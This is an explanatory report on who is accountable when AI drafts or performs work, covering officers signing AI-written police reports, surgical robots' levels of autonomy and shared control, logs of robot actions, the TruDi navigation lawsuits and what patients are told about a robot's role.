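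One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which many people first blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on their panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

The statement that Draft One users sign may play the same role. If a false sentence from the model reaches a trial, the officer has already promised to testify to it, and Axon's guide tells users in capitals that checking the draft is their responsibility. Whether this is unfair depends on how much control the officer had. An officer who was at the scene, has the recording beside the text and has an hour to spare controls the report fully, and deserves the blame for a careless signature. If a department buys the software to save time and expects twice as many reports per shift, it shares the blame.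 The Cigna doctors' pace is hard to explain as 300,000 separate lapses, because somebody designed a process that let them sign in batches.

Blame can also shift from the person to the software, which EFF worries dishonest officers could exploit. Ye uses "unowned judgment" for a judgment that nobody is prepared to stand behind. Such a judgment can carry a valid signature, as when a reviewer signs a report but can't explain an objection pasted in from a model. The person blamed in a moral crumple zone lacked control over the result, whereas the signer of an unowned judgment may have had all the control they needed and never used it.

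### Naming the judgements a person must defend

Ye proposes that institutions decide in advance which judgements a person must be able to explain, endorse, defend and, if necessary, correct. In peer review, these might be the paper's novelty, its main weaknesses and the recommendation. The person would not have to account for every prompt or changed word. In a police report, they might include the grounds for the arrest, what the suspect did with their hands and whether they consented to a search. In the hiring example, the judgement would be the reason for rejecting an applicant whom the recruiter had seen.

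This has advantages over a general disclosure because it focuses effort where a mistake would hurt someone and gives the affected person a specific question to ask. It would have helped Fenzel, who needed to know whether the trooper personally vouched for the statements about the smell of alcohol and the failed sobriety tests.

Ye presents the idea for discussion and does not report testing it. Each checkpoint could become another box to tick, as Draft One's acknowledgement may already be. People who claim a judgement as their own without the time or information to make it are also easier to blame than before, so the remedy could enlarge the crumple zone. It works only if somebody sometimes asks the signatory to explain the judgement without the draft in front of them. Lawyers do this in criminal trials through cross-examination, but few cases get that far, and there is no equivalent for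 recruiters or for doctors answering messages.

Records could supply part of the missing test. Each of the following kinds of evidence is feasible, and each has a weakness.

| Evidence in the record | What it would support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own short account, saved before the draft appears | They formed a view without the AI | It takes time, and some will write one line |
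| The first AI draft and the final text, with the changes marked | What the person corrected or added | A correct draft needs no changes |
| Which recordings or files the person opened, and for how long | They had access to the facts behind the text | An open file is not a read file |
| Cases signed per hour | Whether careful review was possible at all | A slow pace does not prove care |
| Results on realistic planted errors | How often this reviewer catches mistakes | It is an average, and says little about one case |
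| Reasons for each named judgement, in the person's words | Someone can defend it | The person may ask a model to write them |
| Later corrections and successful appeals | How often approved documents were wrong | Most affected people never appeal |

The number of cases signed per hour is the easiest item to collect and the hardest to explain away. A long time spent on a case is weak evidence of a review, but 1.2 seconds is too short for one. Planted errors would be much more informative if they resembled real ones. Airport security staff are already tested this way, with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A program that drafts police reports could change a street name or attribute a remark to the wrong person, record whether the officer caught the error, and restore the correct text before filing. It would have to restore the text every time, because a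 planted error left in the report would be a false statement in a criminal case.

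## How surgeons and surgical robots divide an operation

After an operation, surgeons write and sign an operative note, a summary of what they found and did, which goes into the patient's medical record. Most patients were unconscious during the operation and have no other account to read. If a robot took part, a phrase such as "with robotic assistance" can describe very different divisions of work between surgeon and robot.

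### Three arrangements in use

Most surgical robots copy the surgeon's hand movements. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive. Surgeons used it in about 3.15 million operations in 2025, a figure cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controllers, and robotic arms repeat the movements with instruments inside the patient. Software can scale the movements down, for example so that the instrument travels a quarter as far as the hand. The surgeon can press a clutch to reposition their hands while the instruments stay still.

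The surgeon makes every decision in this arrangement, but the machine can still malfunction. During a test of an experimental console on a live pig, the signal reporting the robot's state stalled for 3.7 minutes, until the team restarted the software (*Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026)).

Other robots carry out a plan. With the TSolution One, used in hip and knee replacements, software plans the operation around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon approves the plan and matches it to the position of the bone, a step called registration. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. If the implant ends up at the wrong angle, the patient would need to know who chose the angle in the plan, whether the registration was accurate, and whether the robot cut where the plan specified. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in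 craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a similar division in dentistry, where software plans the position, angle and depth of the implants, and a robot then drills the jaw and places them itself.

Software can also guide where the surgeon looks while the surgeon alone moves the instruments. Cahill, MacAonghusa and Nunez Duffourc (2026), in *Surgery is Thinking*, distinguish software that only cleans up the video, for instance by removing smoke, from software that takes part in decisions at critical stages. They argue that the second kind becomes part of the surgeon's own thinking. The surgeon is then much like the recruiter who reads a CV with the rank on the screen. A log of instrument movements would not record the AI's part in the decisions, because the surgeon made all the movements.

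### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade robots by level of autonomy, meaning how much a robot decides and does without direct human control. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases for clearances from 2015 to 2023, found 49 surgical robots and graded them on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
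|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Works under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with still less human control, up to full autonomy | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 were the TSolution One, a robot for prostate biopsies and one that harvests hair for transplants.

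Lee and colleagues also compared the FDA's summaries with the manufacturers' websites. Two robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions. The makers of three others, ARTAS iX, CORI and Artemis, advertised such features, but the FDA summaries did not mention them. The review did not investigate whether the advertising was exaggerated or the summaries were incomplete. A patient who looked up one of these three robots in the FDA's database would have found no mention of machine learning.

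The count is now three years old. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, still used figures for 2015 to 2023. *From the operating room to the cloud*, from the same month, described the evidence on autonomous surgery as mostly preclinical. Level 1 robots are therefore probably still the large majority, but the exact numbers will have changed.

Published autonomy scales rate the same surgical robots differently. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put bone-milling robots at level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, removes the bone. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, at level 3, which they define by the patient-specific plan. Both sources put robots that copy the surgeon's hands at level 1, but *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* classes most commercial systems as level 0, or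 no autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* calls the da Vinci a shared-control system, a term other researchers reserve for robots that help steer.

A patient who hears that a "level 3 robot" will operate learns little without knowing which scale the surgeon means. Gumbs and colleagues want hospitals to name and evaluate the level of every tool in the operating room. *The robotic PIANO* makes a more useful proposal to describe each automated function separately, including how control passes back to a person, who can override the function and who is accountable for supervising it. One robot may have several functions at different levels. An injured patient also needs to know what the robot did during the operation, which a description of its functions doesn't cover.

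### The weight at each moment

In shared control, the surgeon and the robot steer the same instrument at the same time. A common formula appears in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), a paper on robots outside surgery:

**u = (1 − α) × u_h + α × u_r**

Here u is the command that the instrument receives, u_h is the human's command, u_r is the robot's command, and α is the robot's weight, from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full robot control). The paper caps α at 0.8 so that the human always has some influence.

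Suppose a surgeon's hand commands a 2 mm movement to the left, and the robot's software commands a 1 mm movement to the right.

| Surgeon's command | Robot's command | Robot's weight | The instrument moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm left | 1 mm right | 0 | 2 mm left |
| 2 mm left | 1 mm right | 0.2 | 1.4 mm left |
| 2 mm left | 1 mm right | 0.5 | 0.5 mm left |
| 2 mm left | 1 mm right | 0.8 | 0.4 mm right |
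| 2 mm left | 2 mm left | 0.8 | 2 mm left |

In the fourth row, the instrument moves in the opposite direction to the surgeon's hand. In the last row, the robot has the same high weight but does not change the movement, because both commands agree. An investigator therefore needs the weight and both commands as well as the instrument's path, since a surgeon could also have commanded a movement of 0.5 mm to the left without the robot's help.

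Averaging the robot's weight over the whole operation would be misleading. In two hypothetical one-hour operations, an instrument cuts the wrong duct during the same six seconds. In the first, the robot's weight is 0.8 for those six seconds and 0 for the rest of the hour, so its average weight is about 0.1%. In the second, the weight is 0 for those six seconds and 0.4 otherwise, so the average is about 40%. The robot mostly steered the cut in the first operation and had no part in it in the second, yet its average weight is much higher in the second.

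The surgeon may not know how control is weighted between human and robot, because software often sets the weight. In *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested shared control on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version built from retired da Vinci hardware. Their software recognises which part of a stitch the operator is making and sets a separate weight for each direction. While the needle goes through the tissue, the robot restrains movement along the wound to prevent tearing and leaves the other directions to the human. The weight also depends on how reliably the camera has been detecting tracking markers. If something blocks the camera's view, the software automatically shifts control towards the human.

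The human's part of that formula is an estimate. The software predicts where the operator is heading and uses the prediction instead of the hand's current position. A log of the formula's inputs would therefore contain this prediction, and an investigator would need the surgeon's real hand movements to check it.

*Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotic system for drilling into the spine that helps more when the surgeon is watching closely and less when they look away. This pushes the surgeon to keep paying attention. An augmented-reality headset measures how much of the time the surgeon looks at the vertebra, the drill or the drilling path. A log of how much the robot helped would be better evidence that the surgeon was paying attention than an open file is that someone read it, although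 a surgeon can stare at a drill while thinking about something else.

Some robots push on the surgeon's hand instead of changing the command. In *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026), volunteers steered a simulated instrument along a wire while a hand controller nudged them towards the right path. With the simpler of two kinds of guidance, they touched the wire less often and finished faster. Because the instrument follows the hand, logs of the two would match perfectly, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the robot had contributed nothing. Only a record of the forces would show that it had helped to move the hand. Stryker's Mako, a commercial orthopaedic robot, already uses force to restrict where the surgeon can move the saw or drill.

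### SRT-H and its worded instructions

The robot does much more in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led from Johns Hopkins University. It performed one part of a gallbladder removal, putting clips on a duct and an artery and cutting between the clips. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. The organs were outside the body, so there was no breathing or blood flow. The system ran on older da Vinci hardware and took longer than a human surgeon, according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins' AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*.

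The surgical robot system SRT-H uses two models. The first, a planner, takes camera images and produces a task instruction in words, a corrective instruction, and a flag that determines which of the two to use. The second turns the chosen instruction into movements. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), gives "move the left gripper closer to me" as an example of a correction. ZME Science quotes a task instruction, "clip third clip right tube", and reports that the system went through 17 steps and corrected itself about six times per procedure.

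Saving these instructions would produce a short log in plain language, a rarity among robot data. Here is an invented extract:

| Time | Instruction | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:10 | Clip third clip right tube | Task | Planner |
| 06:14 | Move the right gripper away from me | Correction | Planner |
| 06:19 | Clip third clip right tube | Task | Planner |
| 06:31 | Move the left gripper closer to me | Correction | Surgeon, by voice |

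People can also steer SRT-H by speaking to it, so without the last column, a reader could not tell the surgeon's corrections from the planner's.

The log would have an advantage over the written reasoning of language models, which often leaves out what changed an answer. The second model acts on the instruction it receives, so the logged words help determine what the robot does rather than describe it afterwards.

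But an instruction describes what the robot should do next, which may differ from what it does. In one of the website's videos, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes when it should clip only one, and the planner then corrects it. If the planner had missed the mistake, the log would contain only a correct instruction, with no sign of a problem. Errors that the planner misses are also the most dangerous ones. The instructions don't include the planner's reasons either, such as why it took a particular tube to be the correct one. They would work well as an index to the video and the movement data, but would be a poor replacement for them.

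### Trials on living animals and people

Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins work, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise such a system and could stop it and take over at any time. Newer trials show how much the human's role can vary.

| Trial | Patients or animals | What people controlled | What the machine controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Surgical Systems, cataract surgery, 2025 | 10 people | The instruments, from a cockpit in the operating room | Guidance on the surgeon's display |
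| UC San Diego, gallbladder removal with humanoid robots, 2026 | 2 pigs | All the robots' surgical movements, from a console | No decisions |
| Yee and colleagues, appendix removal, 2026 | 4 rabbits | Placing the instruments, handing over control, choosing each phase | Movements and electric cutting in three of the four rabbits |
| TU Dresden, holding the bowel, 2026 | Live pigs, early tests | Pointing to the part to grasp, and the main surgical work | Grasping, pulling and holding the bowel |

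The ten cataract patients had no adverse events, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025). The division of work may change as the product develops. ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes AI that identifies tissue and guides the robotic arms, and predicts more automation. Two patients whose notes name the same robot could therefore have had operations in which the work was divided differently. They might not be able to tell unless the notes also give the software version.

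Surgeons controlled the humanoid robots throughout both operations, as UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* makes clear. In one operation, a robot operated with a human surgeon as its assistant, and in the other, two robots worked side by side. Curl (2026) also states that surgeons controlled the robots remotely, but someone who read only the headline, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, would credit the robots with the surgery.

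The rabbit study has the most precise record of control. The surgeon placed the instruments, then handed control to a model trained on recordings of surgeons' movements. The model was in control for 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds in the three successful operations and applied the electric current for 10.8 seconds in total. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the handover before the model could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later.

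During the 34.2 seconds of AI control, the AI made the cut, but the surgeon decided when it was time to cut. The model needed the current phase of the operation, such as lifting or cutting, as an input. Software was supposed to identify the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon pressed a key to indicate each phase. The log of these keypresses is therefore as important as the timings for showing who did what.

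In Dresden, the surgeon instructed the robot with an instrument instead of a key. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot completed the whole task in 17 of 20 attempts on a model abdomen. It gives no success rate for live pigs. If a bowel tore, an investigator would need to know whether the surgeon had pointed to the wrong place or the robot had pulled too hard.

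Company announcements tend to be vaguer. *No Hands on Deck*, an article by the patent firm Mewburn Ellis, reports that Shanghai MedBot's Toumai robot removed a live pig's gallbladder, completing 88% of the steps on the first attempt and the rest "with minimal correction". That wording does not make clear whether a person did any of the correcting. The company has said the system is not approved for use on people.

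### What the robot records and what the note keeps

A robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements has to measure them, so storing them takes little extra work. Yee and colleagues point out that the da Vinci records the motion of its instruments as a by-product, while in ordinary keyhole surgery only the video remains. A public dataset from another commercial robot, the Versius, contains the positions of both hand controllers during operations on people, along with clutch use, scaling and whether the controls were engaged. In 2018 Andrew Hung and colleagues at the University of Southern California used a recorder supplied by Intuitive to capture movements and system events during prostate operations. The newest da Vinci also measures forces to relay them to the surgeon's hands.

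The operative note includes almost none of this. Cahill and colleagues write that hospitals usually leave the video out of the patient's chart and include the surgeon's note instead. A surgeon can note that they used a robot, approved its plan or took over from it, but not a weight that software changed many times a minute and never displayed.

A control record like the one in automated cars, with an entry whenever control changes hands, would suit the rabbit study. It would not suit shared control, in which nobody hands anything over. The useful record depends on the arrangement:

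| Arrangement | What the record needs | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Robot copies the hands | Hand and instrument movements, scaling, clutch, faults | Whether the instrument did what the hand commanded |
| Robot mills to a plan | The plan, every change to it and who made it, the registration, the path cut | Whether the plan, its alignment or the cutting went wrong |
| Software guides the eye | The video with the markings the surgeon saw | What the AI pointed out, and when |
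| Robot pushes on the hand | The forces, as well as the movements | How far the robot steered the surgeon |
| Weighted mix | Both commands and the weight at each moment | Whose command prevailed |
| Robot works under supervision | Handovers, instructions and who gave them, interventions | Which steps the robot performed, and on whose order |

For software that guides the eye, a hospital that saves only the camera's picture, without the markings, loses the evidence of the AI's part.

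The hospital, the manufacturer and the surgeon may each hold or claim some of the data. According to Cahill and colleagues, a hospital can claim ownership of video recorded with its equipment, much as it does with medical records, but patients and surgeons may also claim access. Movement data are harder to get. Varga and colleagues describe the commercial robots with force feedback as closed even to researchers, so a patient is unlikely to get their data without the manufacturer's help. Similarly, in the Tesla cases, only the company could read the file.

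In the EU, a patient's best route to finding out who did what is the right to a copy of their personal data. The Court of Justice held in *FT v DW* (2023) that a patient who suspected mistakes in their dental treatment was entitled to a first copy of their records free of charge, without giving a reason. The same right arguably covers a video or movement log that the hospital can link to the patient, but this is untested for robot data, which also describe the surgeon's performance. The right does not help if nobody kept the log, and the AI Act's logging duty does not give patients access to the logs.

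In the United States, the federal privacy rules known as HIPAA let patients obtain their medical and billing records, and other records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them. These clearly include the operative note, but they may not include a video that the hospital keeps outside the chart for training or a log that the manufacturer keeps for maintenance. Patients may have to sue to get such data.

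Patients who obtain a recording will watch it knowing how the operation ended. Cahill and colleagues warn that hindsight makes a mistake look obvious, and that AI software reviewing the video later could find anatomy that no unaided surgeon would have recognised at the time. To judge fairly, a reviewer would need to see what the surgeon saw, with the same markings and at the same speed.

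## What patients learn about the robot's part

Most patients find out what a surgical robot will do in a conversation before the operation, if they find out at all. Many come to that conversation believing the robot does more than it does.

### What people imagine

*Awareness, perception, knowledge, and attitude toward robotic surgery* (Chan, Kwan and Shelat, 2022) reports a 2017 survey of 472 patients and relatives at a surgical clinic in Singapore. Of these, 206 (43.6%) thought that robotic surgery involved an automated robot, although the most common surgical robots only copy the surgeon's hand movements. Just over half of all respondents had heard of robotic surgery, mostly from the media, so many of the others were probably guessing from the word "robot".

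Other surveys found the same mistake less often. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues) cites a 2016 survey of 747 people in which 21% believed current robots had some autonomous function. In *Robotic-assisted surgery in Egypt*, 71 of 539 patients (13.2%) thought the robot operates while a trained surgeon stands by. The three figures are hard to compare because the questions differed. "Automated" could describe a machine that filters out a surgeon's hand tremor, whereas a surgeon who stands by does nothing unless something goes wrong.

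People can also underestimate the machine's part. Some software shows surgeons where their instruments are but has no robotic arms, so a patient who hears about it may not think of it as taking part in the operation.

### Fifty interviews in Tennessee

The most detailed evidence on what patients want to know comes from Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*. Between April and July 2025 they interviewed 50 people who had had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The interviewers asked about semi-autonomous robots, which can carry out some actions without the surgeon's direct control. They explained these robots first and avoided the term "AI" so that people wouldn't think about other medical uses of AI.

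Twenty-three of the 50 said they had had robot-assisted surgery, 19 said they had not, and 8 did not know. Those eight may never have heard about a robot or may have forgotten, but either way they could not ask what it had done.

The participants then chose, from 18 topics, those they would need to know about before agreeing to semi-autonomous surgery. Of the 50 participants, 49 wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot. The next most common choices were the risk of unexpected complications (44) and the surgical team's experience with robots (43). Fewer wanted to know the robot's level of autonomy (37).

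Patients spoke of a right to know "who or what is operating". They compared the robot to a trainee, because surgeons are expected to tell patients when someone less experienced will do part of the work. The comparison suggests telling patients which steps the robot performs, how experienced it is, and who supervises it. But consent forms in teaching hospitals often state only that trainees may take part, and "with robotic assistance" is just as vague.

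Overall, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but their willingness depended on what the robot would control. In the results section, Wu and colleagues report 43% for control over the instruments and 14% for decisions that could cause a disability. Their abstract gives 46% instead of 43%. The 43% is more likely to be right, because it appears in the detailed results beside the figure for disability. It matches 21 out of 49 answers but no whole number out of 50, so one person probably skipped the question. The discrepancy of about two people does not affect the main finding, a fall from roughly 21 people to 7.

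The interviewers also asked, in separate questions, how much control the surgeon and the robot should each have. Nearly everyone wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the operation, but 38% also wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments. Some may have thought that both could have full control at the same time, as when a driving instructor has a second set of pedals.

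The researchers contacted 572 patients to get 50 interviews, so the participants may have been unusually interested in the subject. Before the questions, the interviewers described several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, which may have raised the willingness figures. The fall from 43% to 14% is more reliable than either number, because the same people answered both questions after the same introduction.

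### The TruDi reports

It is harder for injured patients to learn whether the machine contributed to their injury. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which ear, nose and throat surgeons use to see on a screen where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

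According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. In most cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

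Two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinus operation in June 2022, and her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, who injured a carotid artery, one of the main vessels supplying the brain. Dean performed a similar operation on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed the system.

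Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It added that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

### Why the reports cannot settle the cause

Integra is right about the limits of the FDA reports as evidence. The FDA warns that the reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that nobody should use them alone to assign blame.

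The rise in reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how often surgeons used the system. Reports went from eight in three years to 100 in four, about nine times as many per year. But suppose, using invented numbers, that surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations before the change and 12,500 after it. Both periods would then have 0.8 reports per 100 operations, and the AI would have made no difference to the rate. If the number of operations had only doubled, the rate would have risen more than sixfold. Even that would not prove that the AI was at fault, because doctors may report more problems with a product they have heard is new or risky.

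A more basic difficulty is that "the system gave the wrong position" does not identify which part of the system failed. Tracking an instrument and planning a path with AI are different functions. Integra has recalled TruDi equipment twice for problems that could produce a wrong position even when the AI was working properly. In July 2024 it recalled 265 suction instruments because some were incorrectly calibrated, so the screen might show the tip in the wrong place, according to a copy of the recall record on RegDataLab (2024). In October 2025 it recalled 1,198 adapters that might make the system less accurate than specified when used in certain combinations with the patient tracker (RegDataLab, 2025). Neither record links the faults to the two strokes, which happened earlier.

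An investigator would have to establish what the screen showed, where the instrument really was, whether the AI functions were on, and whether the surgeon relied on them. According to Reuters, Ralph's lawyer argued in a court filing that Dean, judging by his own records, did not realise how close he was to the artery. If so, the display may have been wrong, or Dean may have misread a correct one. A court order keeps the records confidential, so other patients and surgeons cannot learn from them yet.

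The manufacturer often has the best evidence. According to at least 16 FDA reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems rather than the AI, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. The company may well be right, but patients with these monitors could not check.

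The cause of a problem is easier to establish when the hospital documents it immediately. Esposito, Gargiulo and colleagues (2026), in *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery*, reviewed 205 robotic operations on children in Naples and Salerno and found seven technical incidents, none of which harmed a child. In three, the robot's arms lagged behind the surgeon's hand controls. In two, the pedals for cutting and sealing tissue malfunctioned, and in the other two, someone accidentally disconnected a power cable and the system shut down. The disconnections depended on how the hospital had arranged a room that the children's surgeons borrowed from another department, not on a surgeon's mistake or a fault in the robot, so a record that named only "surgeon" or "robot" as the cause would have missed this.

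Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, conclude that it may be practically impossible to reconstruct a cause without audit trails that work across different systems. They list technical logs, maintenance and training records, video where the law allows hospitals to keep it, and an account of what people did. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive will soon help injured patients obtain such evidence. A court will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't help patients injured by older devices.

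### Whom the public holds responsible

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022) describes a survey in which 2,191 people from 78 countries read five short stories about a patient who is harmed. After each story, they chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else was most responsible.

| What happened | Most common answer |
|---|---|
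| A surgeon operating remotely through a robot cuts a major blood vessel | Surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope malfunctions and misinforms the surgeon about the location of a blood vessel, which is then cut | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A surgeon correctly programs a robot to put screws in the spine, and it puts one in the wrong place | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaces a hip as planned, under a surgeon's supervision, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
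| A robot using a technique it developed itself cannot manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7%; surgeon, 33.4%; hospital, 23.3% |

The second story closely resembles what the two Texas patients allege. Almost 70% of respondents blamed the manufacturer, but they were told as a fact that the device had malfunctioned, which the parties in Texas dispute. The third story likewise mentions an investigation that cleared the surgeon. Respondents largely agreed about responsibility when they were told who had contributed what, and agreed much less in the last two stories, where the robot made more of the decisions.

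The researchers emphasise that people blamed even surgeons who had played no part in the decisions, and see this as support for the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for a machine. The stories only partly support this. In the fourth, the surgeon recommended the operation, supervised it and did not intervene. In the fifth, the surgeon referred the patient to the robot. People who blamed the surgeon may have had the referral or the supervision in mind. Respondents also had to choose one party as "most responsible", although in many of the comments, people who chose "someone else" wrote that several parties or nobody was responsible.

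Brar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic surgery*, asked 216 adults in the UK who was responsible for a "freak robotic malfunction (outside of the doctor's control)", and 61.8% held the manufacturer responsible. That wording nearly ruled out the doctor, so the figure can't show whom people would blame after an ordinary operation that went wrong for unclear reasons.

The two surveys also differ on who blamed doctors more often. In the international survey, healthcare workers blamed surgeons more often than other respondents did. In the UK survey, people outside medicine blamed doctors more often. Medical staff may have taken the words "outside of the doctor's control" more literally, which could explain the difference. The UK sample was also small and unusual, with 63% of respondents aged 18 to 24 and more than a third working in or studying medicine. Both surveys recruited people online,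 and neither asked patients about their own operation.

### What a surgeon has to tell the patient

Informed consent requires a doctor to explain the nature of a procedure, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives. Doctors must usually disclose information that is material to the patient's decision, although some US states instead require what doctors customarily disclose. The Vanderbilt interviews suggest that the robot's role is material. The strongest evidence is that interviewees' willingness to have the operation depended on what the robot would control. Nearly all of them also wanted to hear about its role, but this is weaker evidence because people often say yes to more information.

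A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. It doesn't require them to explain what the AI does, which would be more useful to patients. Patients also can't usually expect an explanation from the manufacturer. Under the US learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer that has adequately warned the doctor about the risks generally doesn't have to warn the patient.

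The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) published a white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues that proposes more specific disclosures. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* recommends that surgeons explain the "division of labor" in the operating room, including whether the AI is a diagnostic aid, a navigational guide or an active participant. Surgeons should also describe how they can check and override it, how they trained to use it, and what would change if they operated without it.

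Surgeons will often be unable to make that last disclosure properly. Reuters reports that most AI-enabled devices reach the US market without tests on patients, because manufacturers can rely on their similarity to older devices that had no AI. A surgeon asked how the results compare may have to answer that nobody knows. Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, argue that surgeons should disclose such gaps, including that they can't know exactly how the software reaches its decisions. For an invented patient who worries that a machine will perform parts of her operation, they say the surgeon should explain which parts are automated and what the surgeon will be doing during them. If she still prefers the conventional operation after hearing that the robotic one is likely to have a better result, they say the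 surgeon should perform it or refer her to someone who can.

Hashimoto and colleagues also propose certifying surgeons for particular AI tools. A surgeon who used a tool without being certified for it, did not tell the patient, and harmed them could then be in breach of the consent rules even if the operation met the normal standard of care. A certificate is easy to check, but it would not replace the information about experience that patients asked for. In the Vanderbilt study, 35 of the 50 people wanted to know how many times the robot had performed the surgery.

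### Objections to telling patients more

Patients already receive a lot of information before surgery, and a long list of AI risks could hide what matters. At least half of the Vanderbilt participants wanted to know about 16 of the 18 topics, but they were choosing from a list during an interview, not absorbing the answers shortly before an operation. The sensible response is to start with the division of work, which nearly everyone wanted to know about, and provide the rest in writing or on request. A few sentences may be enough, as these invented examples show:

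| Type of system | Before the operation | After the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot copies the surgeon's hands | "I control every movement. If the robot fails, I will finish without it." | "The robot shut down once when a cable came loose. We restarted it after two minutes." |
| Robot cuts bone to a plan | "Software proposes where to cut. I check the plan, and the robot cuts while I watch." | "I changed the angle in the plan. The robot made all the cuts, and I did not need to stop it." |
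| Software shows the surgeon where the instruments are | "I hold the instruments. The software shows me where they are, and it can be wrong." | "The position on the screen looked wrong near the artery, so I stopped using the software." |

Consent covers only the first column, which is a forecast. Patients can learn what happened only from the second column. Surgeons routinely talk to patients after an operation, but none of these proposals requires them to explain what the robot did. The surgeon's account would also need a log to support it, for the same reasons as any other document a person signs.

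Some people worry that more disclosure would frighten patients away from good treatment. When Reuters published its investigation, the trade editor Paone (2026) complained in *ICYMI* that the agency had "spread some more bad vibes about AI". The concern is reasonable, since readers can easily mistake a count of unconfirmed reports for a count of injuries caused by AI. In Singapore, the odds of preferring robotic surgery were about half as high among people who feared that a robot might perform the wrong surgery.

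Accurate information can also reassure people, because some of their fears come from the false belief that the robot acts alone. Brar and colleagues asked people how comfortable they were with robotic surgery before and after reading a short passage explaining that a surgeon operates the machine from a console. The median stayed at 7 out of 10, but individual answers rose more than chance would explain. The passage also listed three potential benefits and no risks, so the study doesn't show how people would react to balanced information.

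Other disclosures will lead some patients to choose a different operation, but that is no reason to withhold them, because their purpose is to inform that choice. Even without the unconfirmed reports, there is some reason for caution about AI devices. Reuters cites a study of FDA-authorised AI devices in which 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

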